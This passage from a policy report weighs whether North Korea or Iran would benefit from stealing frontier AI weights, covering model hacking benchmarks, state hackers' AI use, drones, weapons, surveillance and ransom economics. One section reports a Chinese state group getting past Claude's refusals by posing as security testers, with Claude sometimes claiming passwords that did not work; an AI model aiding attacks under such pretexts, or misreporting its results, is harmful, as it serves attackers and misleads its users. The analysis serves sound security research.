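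Repeated attempts help even less when the free model never succeeds. In another test, models attacked 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none.

Later results are mixed. In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron ran a single test in which five models attempted the same attack on an isolated test server. Two closed models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded, while GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed.

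Mediafax, relaying a WIRED report, describes a much narrower gap in tests by the evaluation company Vals. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of its objectives in two simulated break-ins, and a free DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder break-in, which required passing through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

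Free models can already do some work that states would value. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the free model GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A state that can do this with a free download has less reason to steal weights, unless its targets install updates quickly or it wants flaws that nobody has published.

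It is uncertain how long the restricted models will keep their advantage. AISI said its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put that model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If free models keep trailing the trend by six to seven months, they will match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its April 2026 release, in May or June 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and the Vals results suggest the wait could be shorter. But someone who stole the model at its release might have had a year's lead in hacking, rather than the few months that the general figures imply.

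A hacker could also reach a restricted model by taking over an account at one of the selected customers, which might be easier than breaking into the developer. Such access would last only until someone noticed, and the developer could watch everything the hacker did with it. That might be acceptable for a brief job, but a private copy would be much better for months of secretly searching for flaws.

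### Unreleased models and AI research

Some of the most capable models are available only inside the companies that built them. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its lag figure may be too low. Banerjee thinks such a model would be the most valuable to steal if it sped up AI research. He imagines one that makes research five times faster, which a country behind in the AI race could use to leap ahead.

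North Korea and Iran are badly placed to benefit from using a model to speed up AI research, because the research depends on experiments and experiments need chips. Suppose that in a small laboratory, thinking and programming take 20% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes 80%. A model that does the thinking and programming five times faster cuts the 20% to 4%, so the project still takes 84% as long as before. A large American or Chinese company can run many experiments at once and would spend less of its time waiting, so a laboratory with a handful of old graphics cards would not get the same speed-up from a model as the company's researchers do.

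Even if it did, five times a very small research effort would still be small. Neither country could train a frontier model with the resources it is known to have, however good its ideas. Banerjee himself assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would want to buy stolen weights for research, and neither North Korea nor Iran is a serious competitor.

Some kinds of AI research need much less hardware. A state with a few servers could adapt a free model to Korean or Persian documents, or build AI into its hacking tools, as Kimsuky's operator seems to have been trying to do. A stolen research model could help with either, but so could the best free models, and an engineer can ask a commercial service about most of this work without arousing suspicion.

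An unreleased model could still be attractive for its other abilities. Stealing a model before release would give the thief a longer lead, and customers would never get the model if the developer decided not to release it. Either state could use a head start in finding software flaws more easily than faster AI research, because finding flaws takes a few servers rather than a data centre.

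## Use in hacking, weapons and surveillance

Hacking is North Korea and Iran's best reason to steal a model rather than use a free one, though the stolen model may be more useful for only a few difficult steps. Drones that pick out their own targets use small specialised models, which engineers can adapt from free software. A frontier language model could help weapons designers or surveillance officials, but free models can probably do most of that work.

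### What AI has done for North Korean hackers

The broadest public assessment is Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), which ranks eight North Korean hacking groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), three groups have reached the top stage, meaning they use AI throughout their work. Four are one stage lower, and Emerald Sleet is two stages lower. Microsoft judged that people still direct all of the groups' operations.

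The group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet overlaps with Kimsuky. Two months earlier, Genians had found Kimsuky setting up AI models on its own server. Emerald Sleet may use less AI than the other groups, but Microsoft may also be missing some of its use, since a model on the hackers' own machines leaves no record with an outside provider.

Most of Microsoft's examples concern speed. Between 8 and 12 June 2026, a group called Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies. In August and September, Onyx Sleet (Microsoft's name for Andariel) produced more than 100 PDF files to lure South Korean users, and the file data show that it made dozens of them within minutes. These numbers measure the hackers' output, but not how many more people fell for the lures or how much more money the hackers made. OKDiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* notes that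 Microsoft could not measure the effect of the synthetic voices and video that Emerald Sleet may have created.

Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) summarises the security firm Expel's findings on HexagonalRodent, a group that Expel attributed to North Korea. The group wrote malware with ChatGPT and Cursor, and in the first three months of 2026 it collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 software developers' computers. The wallets held up to $12 million, but Expel could not confirm how much the group withdrew.

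Even if the hackers took everything, $12 million a quarter would come to $48 million a year, or about 2% of the $2.02 billion that the analysis firm Chainalysis says North Korean hackers stole in 2025. Some of that $48 million would have been stolen without AI. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, told Wired that few of the IT workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled, and that AI lets the less skilled ones run successful campaigns. The hackers in this case used ordinary commercial AI tools.

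North Korean workers also use AI to get jobs at foreign companies. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes one who copied the subtitles of a live video interview into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies expressed interest in him the same day, all for jobs in AI development. 38 North says some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. That suggests an interest in AI technology as well as wages, but the case does not show anyone looking for model weights.

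North Korean hackers have also begun to use AI agents. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) said that hackers were experimenting with agents but that the company had not seen them used at scale. By late October, two North Korean groups were using ARTEX, a free program that its developer had published only in July. The operator gives ARTEX a goal, and its AI agents plan and carry out the attack.

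The ARTEX AI framework adds no new attack techniques, and it makes so many rapid requests that defenders can spot it fairly easily, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). But a Chinese group that used it took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

North Korean hackers are known to have quickly adopted free or cheap AI tools. According to 38 North, the country tends to take the path of least resistance, for example by reusing public code with few changes. This suggests it is less likely to mount a long, expensive operation to steal weights, at least while the free tools keep improving.

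A better model would serve one of the North Korean hackers' interests, which is finding software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack*, Google found in May 2026 that North Korean state hackers were using AI to look for such flaws. Google also reported its first case of attackers using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, but those were different attackers.

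### Iran, and a Chinese comparison

The evidence on Iran is thinner. The Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל: איראן עברה לשימוש ב-AI במבצעי הסייבר שלה* reports Google's September 2026 findings on APT42, a group probably tied to the Revolutionary Guards. The group had moved beyond researching targets and drafting phishing messages, and was using language models, including Google's Gemini, to build infrastructure for attacks. It had also tried to work out how some software checks its licences, so that it could get round security products. Google blocked the accounts involved. Iran's mission to the United Nations denies that the country starts any offensive cyber operation, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* (2025).

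Some of Iran's best-known attacks needed no AI. In 2023 the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers got into control equipment at American water utilities that had not changed the factory password, "1111". As long as such targets remain, better AI adds little to attacks of this kind, but it would matter more against a well-defended military or government network.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. It is the clearest public case of a state hacking campaign in which AI did most of the work. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be security testers. They succeeded against only a few targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The group needed only ordinary accounts, but it lost them once Anthropic noticed.

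### What the best models do in a simulated attack

AISI has tested how far models can get through a simulated company network on their own. In this 32-step test, called The Last Ones, the free model Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models. As *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it, the model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, take apart unfamiliar software and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

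Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, including both what the model read and what it wrote. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

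With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the rise from three to six. But the newer version also solved a second simulation, based on industrial control systems, that the earlier version never solved. Both versions had the same name, so the capabilities a thief gets may depend on which version is on the server at the time of the theft.

A thief with few chips would also get less out of the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to get further with more tokens.

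The simulated network had no defenders and weak security, and the model started inside it. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

In December 2026 AISI partly answered that question with Zero Energy, a harder simulation. The simulated network has stronger controls, including software that automatically blocks some attacks, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, too large a difference from GPT-5.6 Sol to attribute to luck.

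The test was still far from a real break-in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was watching the network, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, as in the comparison with Kimi K3.

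The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That price is low enough that North Korea's or Iran's motive for stealing the weights would be OpenAI's refusal to sell them the service rather than its cost.

A state with one eight-chip server could repeat such an attack, though slowly. The model in the earlier example wrote about 25 tokens a second in each of five long sessions. If the stolen model is the same size and writes a tenth of the 73.1 million tokens, writing those 7.3 million tokens would take about three and a half days, plus some hours for reading the rest. The server could run five attacks at once, so it might manage about ten a week.

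The state could get more out of its servers by using the stolen model only where free models get stuck. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model continuing an attack where another had stopped, which saved time and money. Hackers could similarly use a free model to explore and the stolen one only for the two or three steps that need it.

### What the gain might be worth

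Cryptocurrency theft is the easiest of these uses to value, because the proceeds are already in money. Suppose North Korea steals $2 billion a year, close to the Chainalysis figure for 2025, and a stolen model increases that by 10% for six months, until free models are just as good. The stolen model would then be worth $100 million ($2 billion × 10% × ½ year).

This is an illustration and not a forecast. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

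| Input changed | Low value | Model's worth | High value | Model's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly take | $660 million | $33 million | $3 billion | $150 million |
| Increase due to the model | 1% | $10 million | 50% | $500 million |
| Length of the advantage | 1 month | $17 million | 12 months | $200 million |

The model is worth about $550,000 with all three inputs at their low values and $1.5 billion with all three at their high values. The low figure might not pay for the servers.

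The amount stolen each year is the most certain of the three, because anyone can follow cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers. The low value is Chainalysis's figure for 2023. The length of the advantage is harder to predict, but how far free models lag behind gives some guide. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects free models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

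The increase due to the model is by far the least known. Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI has added to North Korea's thefts, let alone how much a better model would add. AISI's tests can't provide one, because finishing a simulated attack six times as often as a free model does not mean stealing six times as much. Moving through a network is only one stage of a theft. The hackers also have to get in, usually by tricking an employee, and then launder the money.

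A gain of 10% would result if a fifth of the yearly take came from thefts in which the network was the main obstacle, and a stolen model increased the take from those thefts by half (20% × 50% = 10%). If such thefts made up only a twentieth of the take, the gain would be 2.5%, or $25 million over six months. If they made up half, and the model doubled the take from them, the gain would be 50%. All of these shares are guesses.

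According to Chainalysis, a single theft from the exchange Bybit also accounted for $1.5 billion of the $2.02 billion total in 2025. The hackers compromised a developer's computer at the company that made Bybit's wallet software, then altered what Bybit's staff saw when they approved a transfer. If a stolen model gave North Korea a 7% chance of one more theft that size, it would be worth about $105 million on average, roughly the same as the central estimate, but it would most likely earn nothing extra.

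A 10% increase would also go unnoticed in the yearly totals, which tripled between 2023 and 2025. North Korea's own officials might never know whether the stolen model had helped.

The estimate leaves out espionage, which matters more to Iran because it gets much less of its money from cryptocurrency theft than North Korea does. A single break-in at a foreign defence ministry could be worth more than $100 million to Iran's leaders, but what they would learn has no market price.

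### Drones

In March 2025, after watching a test of attack drones that state media said used AI, Kim Jong Un said unmanned equipment and AI should be the top priority in modernising the armed forces. At another drone test in September, he called for rapid AI development and more mass production. Kim was asking for weapons that can find and hit targets, and a stolen language model would not help much with that.

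A drone needs a vision model to recognise a tank, and runs it on a small onboard computer. Popular free models for detecting objects in images have between a few million and several tens of millions of parameters. The language model in the earlier example has a trillion, at least 10,000 times as many. It would not fit on the drone's computer and would take too long to answer.

Iran's Shahed-136, the attack drone it supplied to Russia from 2022, originally flew to fixed coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation, without AI. In June 2025 Ukrainian officials described a newer version with a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models. Jetson Orin modules have 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory, while the example language model needs 500 gigabytes even after its weights are rounded to save memory. Export controls also cover these modules, but the modules are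 small, cheap and common in civilian robots.

Drone designers are more likely to lack pictures than a model. To train a system to recognise South Korean or American vehicles, they need thousands of aerial images showing the vehicles in different weather and partly hidden, with each vehicle labelled. A general model could speed up the labelling and write some of the flight software, but free models can do both.

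North Korea can also learn from Russia, its ally. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in June 2025 that Russia was helping North Korea set up production of Shahed-type drones. Russian engineers have lost thousands of drones to Ukrainian jamming and could teach North Korea things that are not in any American model.

### Missile and nuclear engineering

General models are more useful for designing weapons than as part of the weapons themselves. An engineer might ask a model to write a program that simulates the heat on a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, translate foreign papers on rocket fuel, or suggest a substitute for a part that sanctions have made hard to buy.

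Much of this looks like ordinary engineering, so a commercial service would often answer questions about it from a user with a false name, and a free model would answer them in private. Providers are stricter about nuclear weapons. In 2025 Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency built a filter to detect dangerous questions about them, but a free model has no such filter.

Both states also advanced their weapons programs considerably without this kind of help. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and first flew a solid-fuel intercontinental missile in 2023. Its remaining problems, such as putting several warheads on one missile, require test flights and special materials. Iran's main constraints are its supply of enriched uranium, the risk of further attacks and whether its leaders decide to build a bomb. A language model cannot enrich uranium, and a commercial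 developer is unlikely to have trained one on secret bomb designs.

A stolen frontier model would probably help North Korea's nuclear weapons program most with simulation. The country has not tested a nuclear device since 2017, so its designers have to rely more on simulations to judge whether a new design would work. The physics programs that run them are often old, large and hard to modify. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as the free GLM-5.2. If North Korean designers are stuck on similar work, the stolen model might save them months. However, nobody outside the country knows whether they are, and a simulation's accuracy is limited by the test data behind it.

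Iran might want a model to help make up for the loss of nuclear scientists. Israel says it killed at least 14 of them in June 2025. A model could do some of their calculations and help younger engineers learn the published physics. It could not replace what the scientists had learned from their own experiments, unless they had written it down.

North Korean researchers have also published papers on using AI to keep nuclear reactors safe, and a 2022 study in which they trained a program by trial and error to play out a battle, according to 38 North's 2024 survey of the country's AI research. Both lines of work use small models built for one purpose.

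### Command systems

Military staff could use a language model to summarise field reports or compare possible plans. The free models that Kimsuky seems to have installed can already search and summarise documents, and military staff are unlikely to need a frontier model's extra accuracy enough to justify stealing one.

38 North predicts that North Korea will experiment with AI in the command of its strategic forces. The country's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, but this would not require handing the decision to AI. Kim Jong Un could, for example, give officers orders in advance.

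A stolen American model would also be an odd choice for the job. Its new owners could not rule out that the developer had trained it to behave differently in some situations, and even a model without such training makes mistakes. Iran has even less reason to consider it because it has no nuclear weapons. In 2023 Iranian officials claimed a more modest use of AI, in the software that plans the route of the Abu Mahdi naval cruise missile, which is a task for specialised programs.

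### Surveillance and propaganda

Iran already uses AI to watch its population. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had used drones and facial recognition to enforce the rules on women's headscarves. Facial recognition, like target recognition, uses small vision models. North Korean researchers have published papers on recognising faces and tracking several moving objects at once, and they did this work on old graphics cards.

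A language model would be more useful for reading what people write. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of North Korea that secretly took a screenshot every five minutes and kept it in a folder the owner could not open. If six million phones did this for an hour each day, they would produce 72 million screenshots daily. Officials could not read them all, but a model could pick out the suspicious ones.

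A smaller model is better for reading screenshots from phones. The computing power needed to read a page rises with the number of parameters a model uses, so a free model that uses a twentieth as many as a larger one can read about 20 times as much text on the same chips. The smaller model will miss more hints and jokes, but a police state that can question anyone it likes may not mind false alarms, and it could pass doubtful cases to a larger free model. North Korea would also have to collect the screenshots, which a better model would not help with.

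Iran's propagandists seem to be managing well enough with commercial AI services. ynet reports that Iranian operators had language models write detailed instructions for image generators, specifying even lighting and skin texture, to create realistic faces for fake accounts. They also told the models to write as energy analysts or experts in psychological warfare. In July 2025 Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI-generated content, over twice as many as a year earlier, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. That count combines Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and it doesn't measure how many people believed the content.

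A state that wants more persuasive propaganda could train a free model instead of stealing a larger one, which might also persuade more people but would need far more hardware to run. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, more than the researchers would expect from making the model bigger. After such training, a small free model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best. Fluent writing also does not fix the reason most propaganda fails, which is that few people see it.

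### What Iran's copy of an American drone required

Iran's experience with a captured American drone shows how long it can take to turn captured technology into something useful. In December 2011, Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth spy drone that had come down on its territory. Iran claimed its specialists had taken control of the aircraft, while US officials blamed a malfunction.

In May 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy of the RQ-170 drone it had captured, and in November it said the copy had flown. In 2016 it showed a smaller, armed version. In February 2018, more than six years after the capture, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed into its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design came from the RQ-170.

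Iran's engineers could not learn how to make the drone's engine, sensors or radar-absorbing materials just from having the original. They copied the shape and substituted parts they could build or buy, and outside analysts doubt that their copy is nearly as hard to detect. They could do even that only because Iran had been building drones since the 1980s and had factories, test pilots and a military that wanted more of them. Copying the ScanEagle, a much simpler American drone, took less time. Iran said it had captured one in December 2012 and unveiled its own version the next year.

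Stolen weights don't have to be manufactured. The copy is identical to the original and, if the thief has the right chips, works as well on the first day as it did for the developer. The thief still has to connect the model to hacking tools, give it the right documents, learn which jobs it does well and persuade experienced officers to rely on it. North Korean hackers took up ARTEX about three months after its release, although it came ready to use. Iran could spend six years on the RQ-170 because a drone design stays useful for decades, but a stolen model loses its advantage when free models catch up. If North Korea's hackers took three months to learn to use a stolen model well, and free models caught up after six, the $100 million in the central estimate would fall to $50 million.

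## Ransom and extortion

A thief who demands a ransom for stolen weights does not have to spend months learning to use the model. North Korean hackers have extorted companies for about a decade, and so have Iranians with ties to their government. However, most of the victims known to have paid North Korea needed their files back, whereas an AI developer would still have its own copy of the weights. The thief could only threaten to publish or sell the stolen copy, which gives a developer less reason to pay than a hospital has when it loses access to its X-rays.

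### Locking files: WannaCry and Maui

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key, which the victim can test on the files at once. Locking files would achieve little against a frontier developer, because it keeps copies of the weights on all the machines that serve its customers, and a hacker would have to lock every copy, including backups. Data extortion, in which the hacker threatens to release stolen data, requires only one copy of the weights.

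North Korea's best-known ransomware, WannaCry, earned almost nothing. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. According to a US Department of Justice criminal complaint made public in 2018, the program searched each victim's local network for vulnerable machines and tried random internet addresses, so it could spread without anyone opening an attachment. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, which cancelled 6,912 appointments within a week.

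WannaCry demanded $300 in bitcoin for each computer, rising to $600 after three days. By early August, about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000, or roughly $424 each. If the program infected 200,000 computers, only about one in 600 led to a payment. An assistant attorney general put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions, when the US Department of Justice announced charges in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

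The return was poor mainly because the hackers had built no automatic way to match a payment to a key. Victims who paid had to send the hackers proof, and most seem to have got nothing back. The NHS advised its organisations not to pay, and none did. The program also infected victims at random, so many must have had backups or files worth less than $300. Marcus Hutchins, who later wrote Expel's report on HexagonalRodent, cut the outbreak short on its first day by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

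Some researchers have wondered whether the hackers wanted money at all, or whether the program escaped before it was finished. But the hackers did collect the payments that August and converted them into Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

The Maui ransomware, which the Andariel group used from 2021, worked much better as a business. In May 2021 it locked four servers at a medical provider in Kansas, including the one that held X-rays. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Seizure Warrants* (2024), the provider paid 1.77 bitcoin in two instalments, then worth about $100,000, and received the decryption keys. The ransom note also threatened to post the files online, so Andariel was already combining the two methods. In 2023 a South Korean manufacturer, which the same hackers had attacked with different ransomware, negotiated with them by email and paid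 about $130,000. SecureWorld (2024) reports that the group attacked at least five American health care providers.

The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks* (2024) alleges that the hackers spent the ransoms on espionage. Middlemen in Hong Kong laundered the payments, and at least once, someone withdrew the money in yuan from a cash machine beside the bridge between China and North Korea. The group used the proceeds to rent servers, from which it broke into American defence contractors, two US Air Force bases and the office of NASA's inspector general. It took terabytes of data, including old technical information on military aircraft and a limited amount on uranium processing. A joint advisory by the FBI and other agencies, summarised by the American Hospital Association (2024), also says that Andariel funds its spying through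 ransomware.

Sums like these are trivial for a government, but they can cover a hacking unit's expenses. A unit that must pay for its own servers might ransom a stolen model even if its leaders would prefer to keep the theft secret. The income was also insecure, as US authorities had seized or blocked about $614,000 from the group's ransoms and related laundering by July 2024.

### Threatening to release data

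Data extortion has a mixed record. In May 2016 hackers took the names, addresses and phone numbers of about 10.3 million customers of Interpark, a South Korean online shop. Softpedia's *Hackers asking for $2.66 million or they'll release the data* reports that the hackers demanded 3 billion won in bitcoin, or about 26 US cents per customer. Interpark did not pay, according to Business Insurance (2016).

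South Korean police blamed North Korea for the theft, which they called "a criminal act of earning foreign currency" in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2016). They cited malware and internet addresses from earlier attacks, and words in the emails that only North Koreans use. International Business Times UK's *North Korea accused of hacking and extorting South Korean 'Amazon'* noted that the police published little technical evidence and that anyone could have planted the vocabulary. North Korea denied involvement.

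Regulators later fined Interpark 50% more than the hackers had demanded, as the blogger Dissent (2016) relayed in *Online mall Interpark fined 4.5 bln won ($3.8 million) over data leak*. But the fine was for failing to protect the data, so paying the hackers would probably not have prevented it. Paying a ransom wouldn't undo a break-in at an AI developer either, or stop regulators and investors from asking questions about it.

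The cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb received a similar demand in 2017. South Korea's intelligence service said North Korean hackers had demanded 6 billion won to delete customers' personal information, according to a South Korean newspaper cited by The Express Tribune. The hackers had also stolen 7.6 billion won in cryptocurrency, which was worth about 90 billion won by the time of the report.

The best-documented Iranian case is the 2017 extortion of the American television company HBO. The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Behzad Mesri used employees' accounts to steal unaired episodes and scripts for *Game of Thrones* (*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Iranian National*). He claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of data, more than the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fill. He demanded $5.5 million on 23 July, raised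 the demand to $6 million three days later, and told HBO on 29 July to start paying that day.

HBO offered $250,000 and called it a "bounty payment", the term companies use for rewards to people who report security flaws. Digital Trends reports that the hacker published the offer. Mesri leaked some of the material over the following weeks, but the leaks don't seem to have hurt HBO much. The season finale in late August drew about 12 million viewers on its first broadcast, a record for the series at the time.

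Mesri had earlier hacked for Iran's military, but prosecutors did not allege that he extorted HBO for the state. He seems to have been one of the contractors who work both for the government and for themselves. A hacker like that might ransom a stolen model because he lacks the hardware to run it and no official wants it.

Of North Korea's known extortion schemes, those involving the IT workers it places in foreign companies most closely resemble weight theft. The Record's *The latest in North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme* describes one worker who copied an employer's proprietary data almost as soon as the job began. The security firm Secureworks investigated several cases in which such workers demanded money from former employers, a tactic it had not seen in earlier schemes. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that these workers have also held companies'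 source code for ransom and sometimes published it.

According to 38 North, some of these workers seek out jobs at AI companies. A junior remote programmer would probably not have access to frontier weights, but might know someone who does. The FBI also says the workers extorted employers after being discovered, by which time they had no salary to lose. A spy who stole weights for secret use could also demand a ransom if the developer noticed the theft, so a ransom demand would not prove that money had been the original aim.

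### Iranian hackers and ransomware gangs

Some Iranian state hackers earn money by helping ransomware gangs. In August 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies reported that a group often called Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten had broken into American networks and given access to members of three ransomware operations (ALPHV, NoEscape and RansomHouse) for a share of the ransom payments. The group also helped them lock the networks and plan the extortion. It stayed vague about its nationality, even with these partners.

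The same group stole data for the Iranian government. The FBI thought the government had probably not approved the ransomware work, partly because the hackers worried about officials watching their cryptocurrency. That again suggests the hackers were working for their own profit, although the government may not have tried very hard to stop them.

In 2025 the security company Morphisec reported that Pay2Key, a ransomware service it connected to Fox Kitten, offered its users 80% of the takings instead of the usual 70% if they attacked Iran's enemies. The operators claimed more than $4 million in about four months. A hacker group with these contacts could hand a stolen model to a gang that negotiates ransoms professionally, and the developer might never learn that Iranians had taken it.

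In at least one case, a ransom demand may have been a pretext. In 2020 a group called Black Shadow, which Israeli officials have since linked to Iran, stole files from the Israeli insurer Shirbit and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth just under $1 million. Shirbit refused, and the group published customers' identity documents. Many Israeli analysts thought the group had wanted to cause embarrassment from the start. An AI developer that suspects its blackmailer of the same motive has little reason to pay.

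### What a developer would be paying for

Hackers who copied a frontier model could write to its developer under an invented name. To prove they had the model, they could attach a million of its weights for the developer to compare with its own copy. The developer would then have to estimate how much it would lose if they published the rest.

A leak may cost the developer less than it first appears. Large companies would not want to build products on stolen software, and the main cloud providers would refuse to host it. The developer would mostly lose customers who care little about the law or who live in countries where the developer can't easily sue. Previous leaks did limited damage. Meta released the next version of LLaMA to the public four months after the first leaked, and Mistral raised €600 million about five months after its own leak. Neither case is a close match, though, because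 Meta wasn't selling LLaMA and the leaked Mistral model was old.

For example, a developer that earned $20 billion a year from its best model would lose $200 million if publication of the weights cut that income by 2% for six months, until free models caught up.

The developer shouldn't pay the full $200 million to avoid that loss, because the hackers might publish the weights after taking the money, or might never have published them anyway. If it thinks the chance of publication is 80% without payment and 30% with it, payment lowers the risk by 50 percentage points and is worth at most $100 million (50% × $200 million). If it trusts the hackers less and puts the chance after payment at 60%, it should pay at most $40 million.

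The figure also falls as the model ages. In this example, the possible loss shrinks by nearly $8 million a week if it declines steadily, so the developer gains by prolonging the talks. The table shows the most the developer should pay at three dates.

| Time since the theft | Possible loss | Most worth paying if payment cuts the risk by 50 points | If it cuts the risk by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
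| None | $200 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 3 months | $100 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| 5 months | $33 million | $17 million | $7 million |

Mesri had the same problem with HBO, since a script is worth nothing to a blackmailer once the episode has aired. That may be why he set his deadline only six days after his first email. The developer can also reduce the loss by releasing a better model sooner than planned.

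### Why nobody can check a deletion

Blackmailers usually promise to delete the stolen data, but they can't prove that they have. They could film themselves erasing a disk, hand over passwords or sign a statement and still keep a second copy, which no technical test could rule out.

Paying a ransom does not guarantee that the thieves will delete the stolen data. The ALPHV gang attacked Change Healthcare, an American payments company, in 2024, and the company's parent paid $22 million. Within weeks another gang claimed to have the same data and demanded more. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the deletion. In May 2025, someone used the data to blackmail individual school districts. When British police took over the LockBit gang's servers in February 2024, they found data from victims who had already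 paid.

A developer can see whether its stolen weights have appeared in public. It could therefore pay the ransom in instalments for as long as they stay unpublished, which gives the hackers a reason not to release them. But the developer could not see a private sale or hackers in Pyongyang using the model, so North Korea could take the ransom, publish nothing and continue to use its copy undetected.

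Criminal gangs have some reason to keep their promises because they want future victims to pay. A thief who steals one model and expects never to steal another has less reason to do so. North Korea has had a poor reputation since WannaCry, although Andariel did send the Kansas provider its decryption keys. North Korean hackers could demand money under a new name each time, but victims would then have no record of kept promises to rely on.

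### The sanctions on paying

An American developer would also risk breaking the law by paying a ransom. US sanctions ban nearly all dealings with the governments of North Korea and Iran, and the Treasury has sanctioned many individual hackers, including Park Jin Hyok, the programmer charged over WannaCry. In guidance updated in 2021, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) warned that a company could face a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned hacker even if it did not know who the hacker was. The maximum penalty is generally twice the payment, so a $75 million ransom could bring a $150 million fine. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

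A company can apply to OFAC for permission to pay, but under its guidance OFAC will presume that the request should be denied. It will also count prompt reporting and cooperation with investigators heavily in the company's favour. OFAC doesn't appear to have publicly fined a ransomware victim simply for paying. The Kansas provider reported its attack to the FBI, and the authorities pursued the hackers' money and tried to return it to victims.

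A developer that paid a ransom could not expect such lenient treatment if the government had already named the thief. The theft of a frontier model would attract far more investigators than a ransomware attack on a hospital, and negotiators, banks and insurers would want to know who was behind it before handling a payment. The hackers would therefore have to conceal their nationality until the money arrived. If the US government blamed North Korea or Iran before then, an ordinary company would probably not pay.

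### How large a ransom could be

The largest ransom on public record appears to be $75 million. The security company Zscaler reported the payment in 2024 without naming the victim, and Chainalysis confirmed it. Bloomberg later identified the payer as the American drug distributor Cencora and reported that it paid in three instalments after a first demand of $150 million. The hackers seem to have stolen data without disrupting Cencora's operations, so the case shows that a threat to release data can bring in a large ransom. But that data included patients' medical details, whose release could harm thousands of people for years, while model weights lose most of their commercial value within months.

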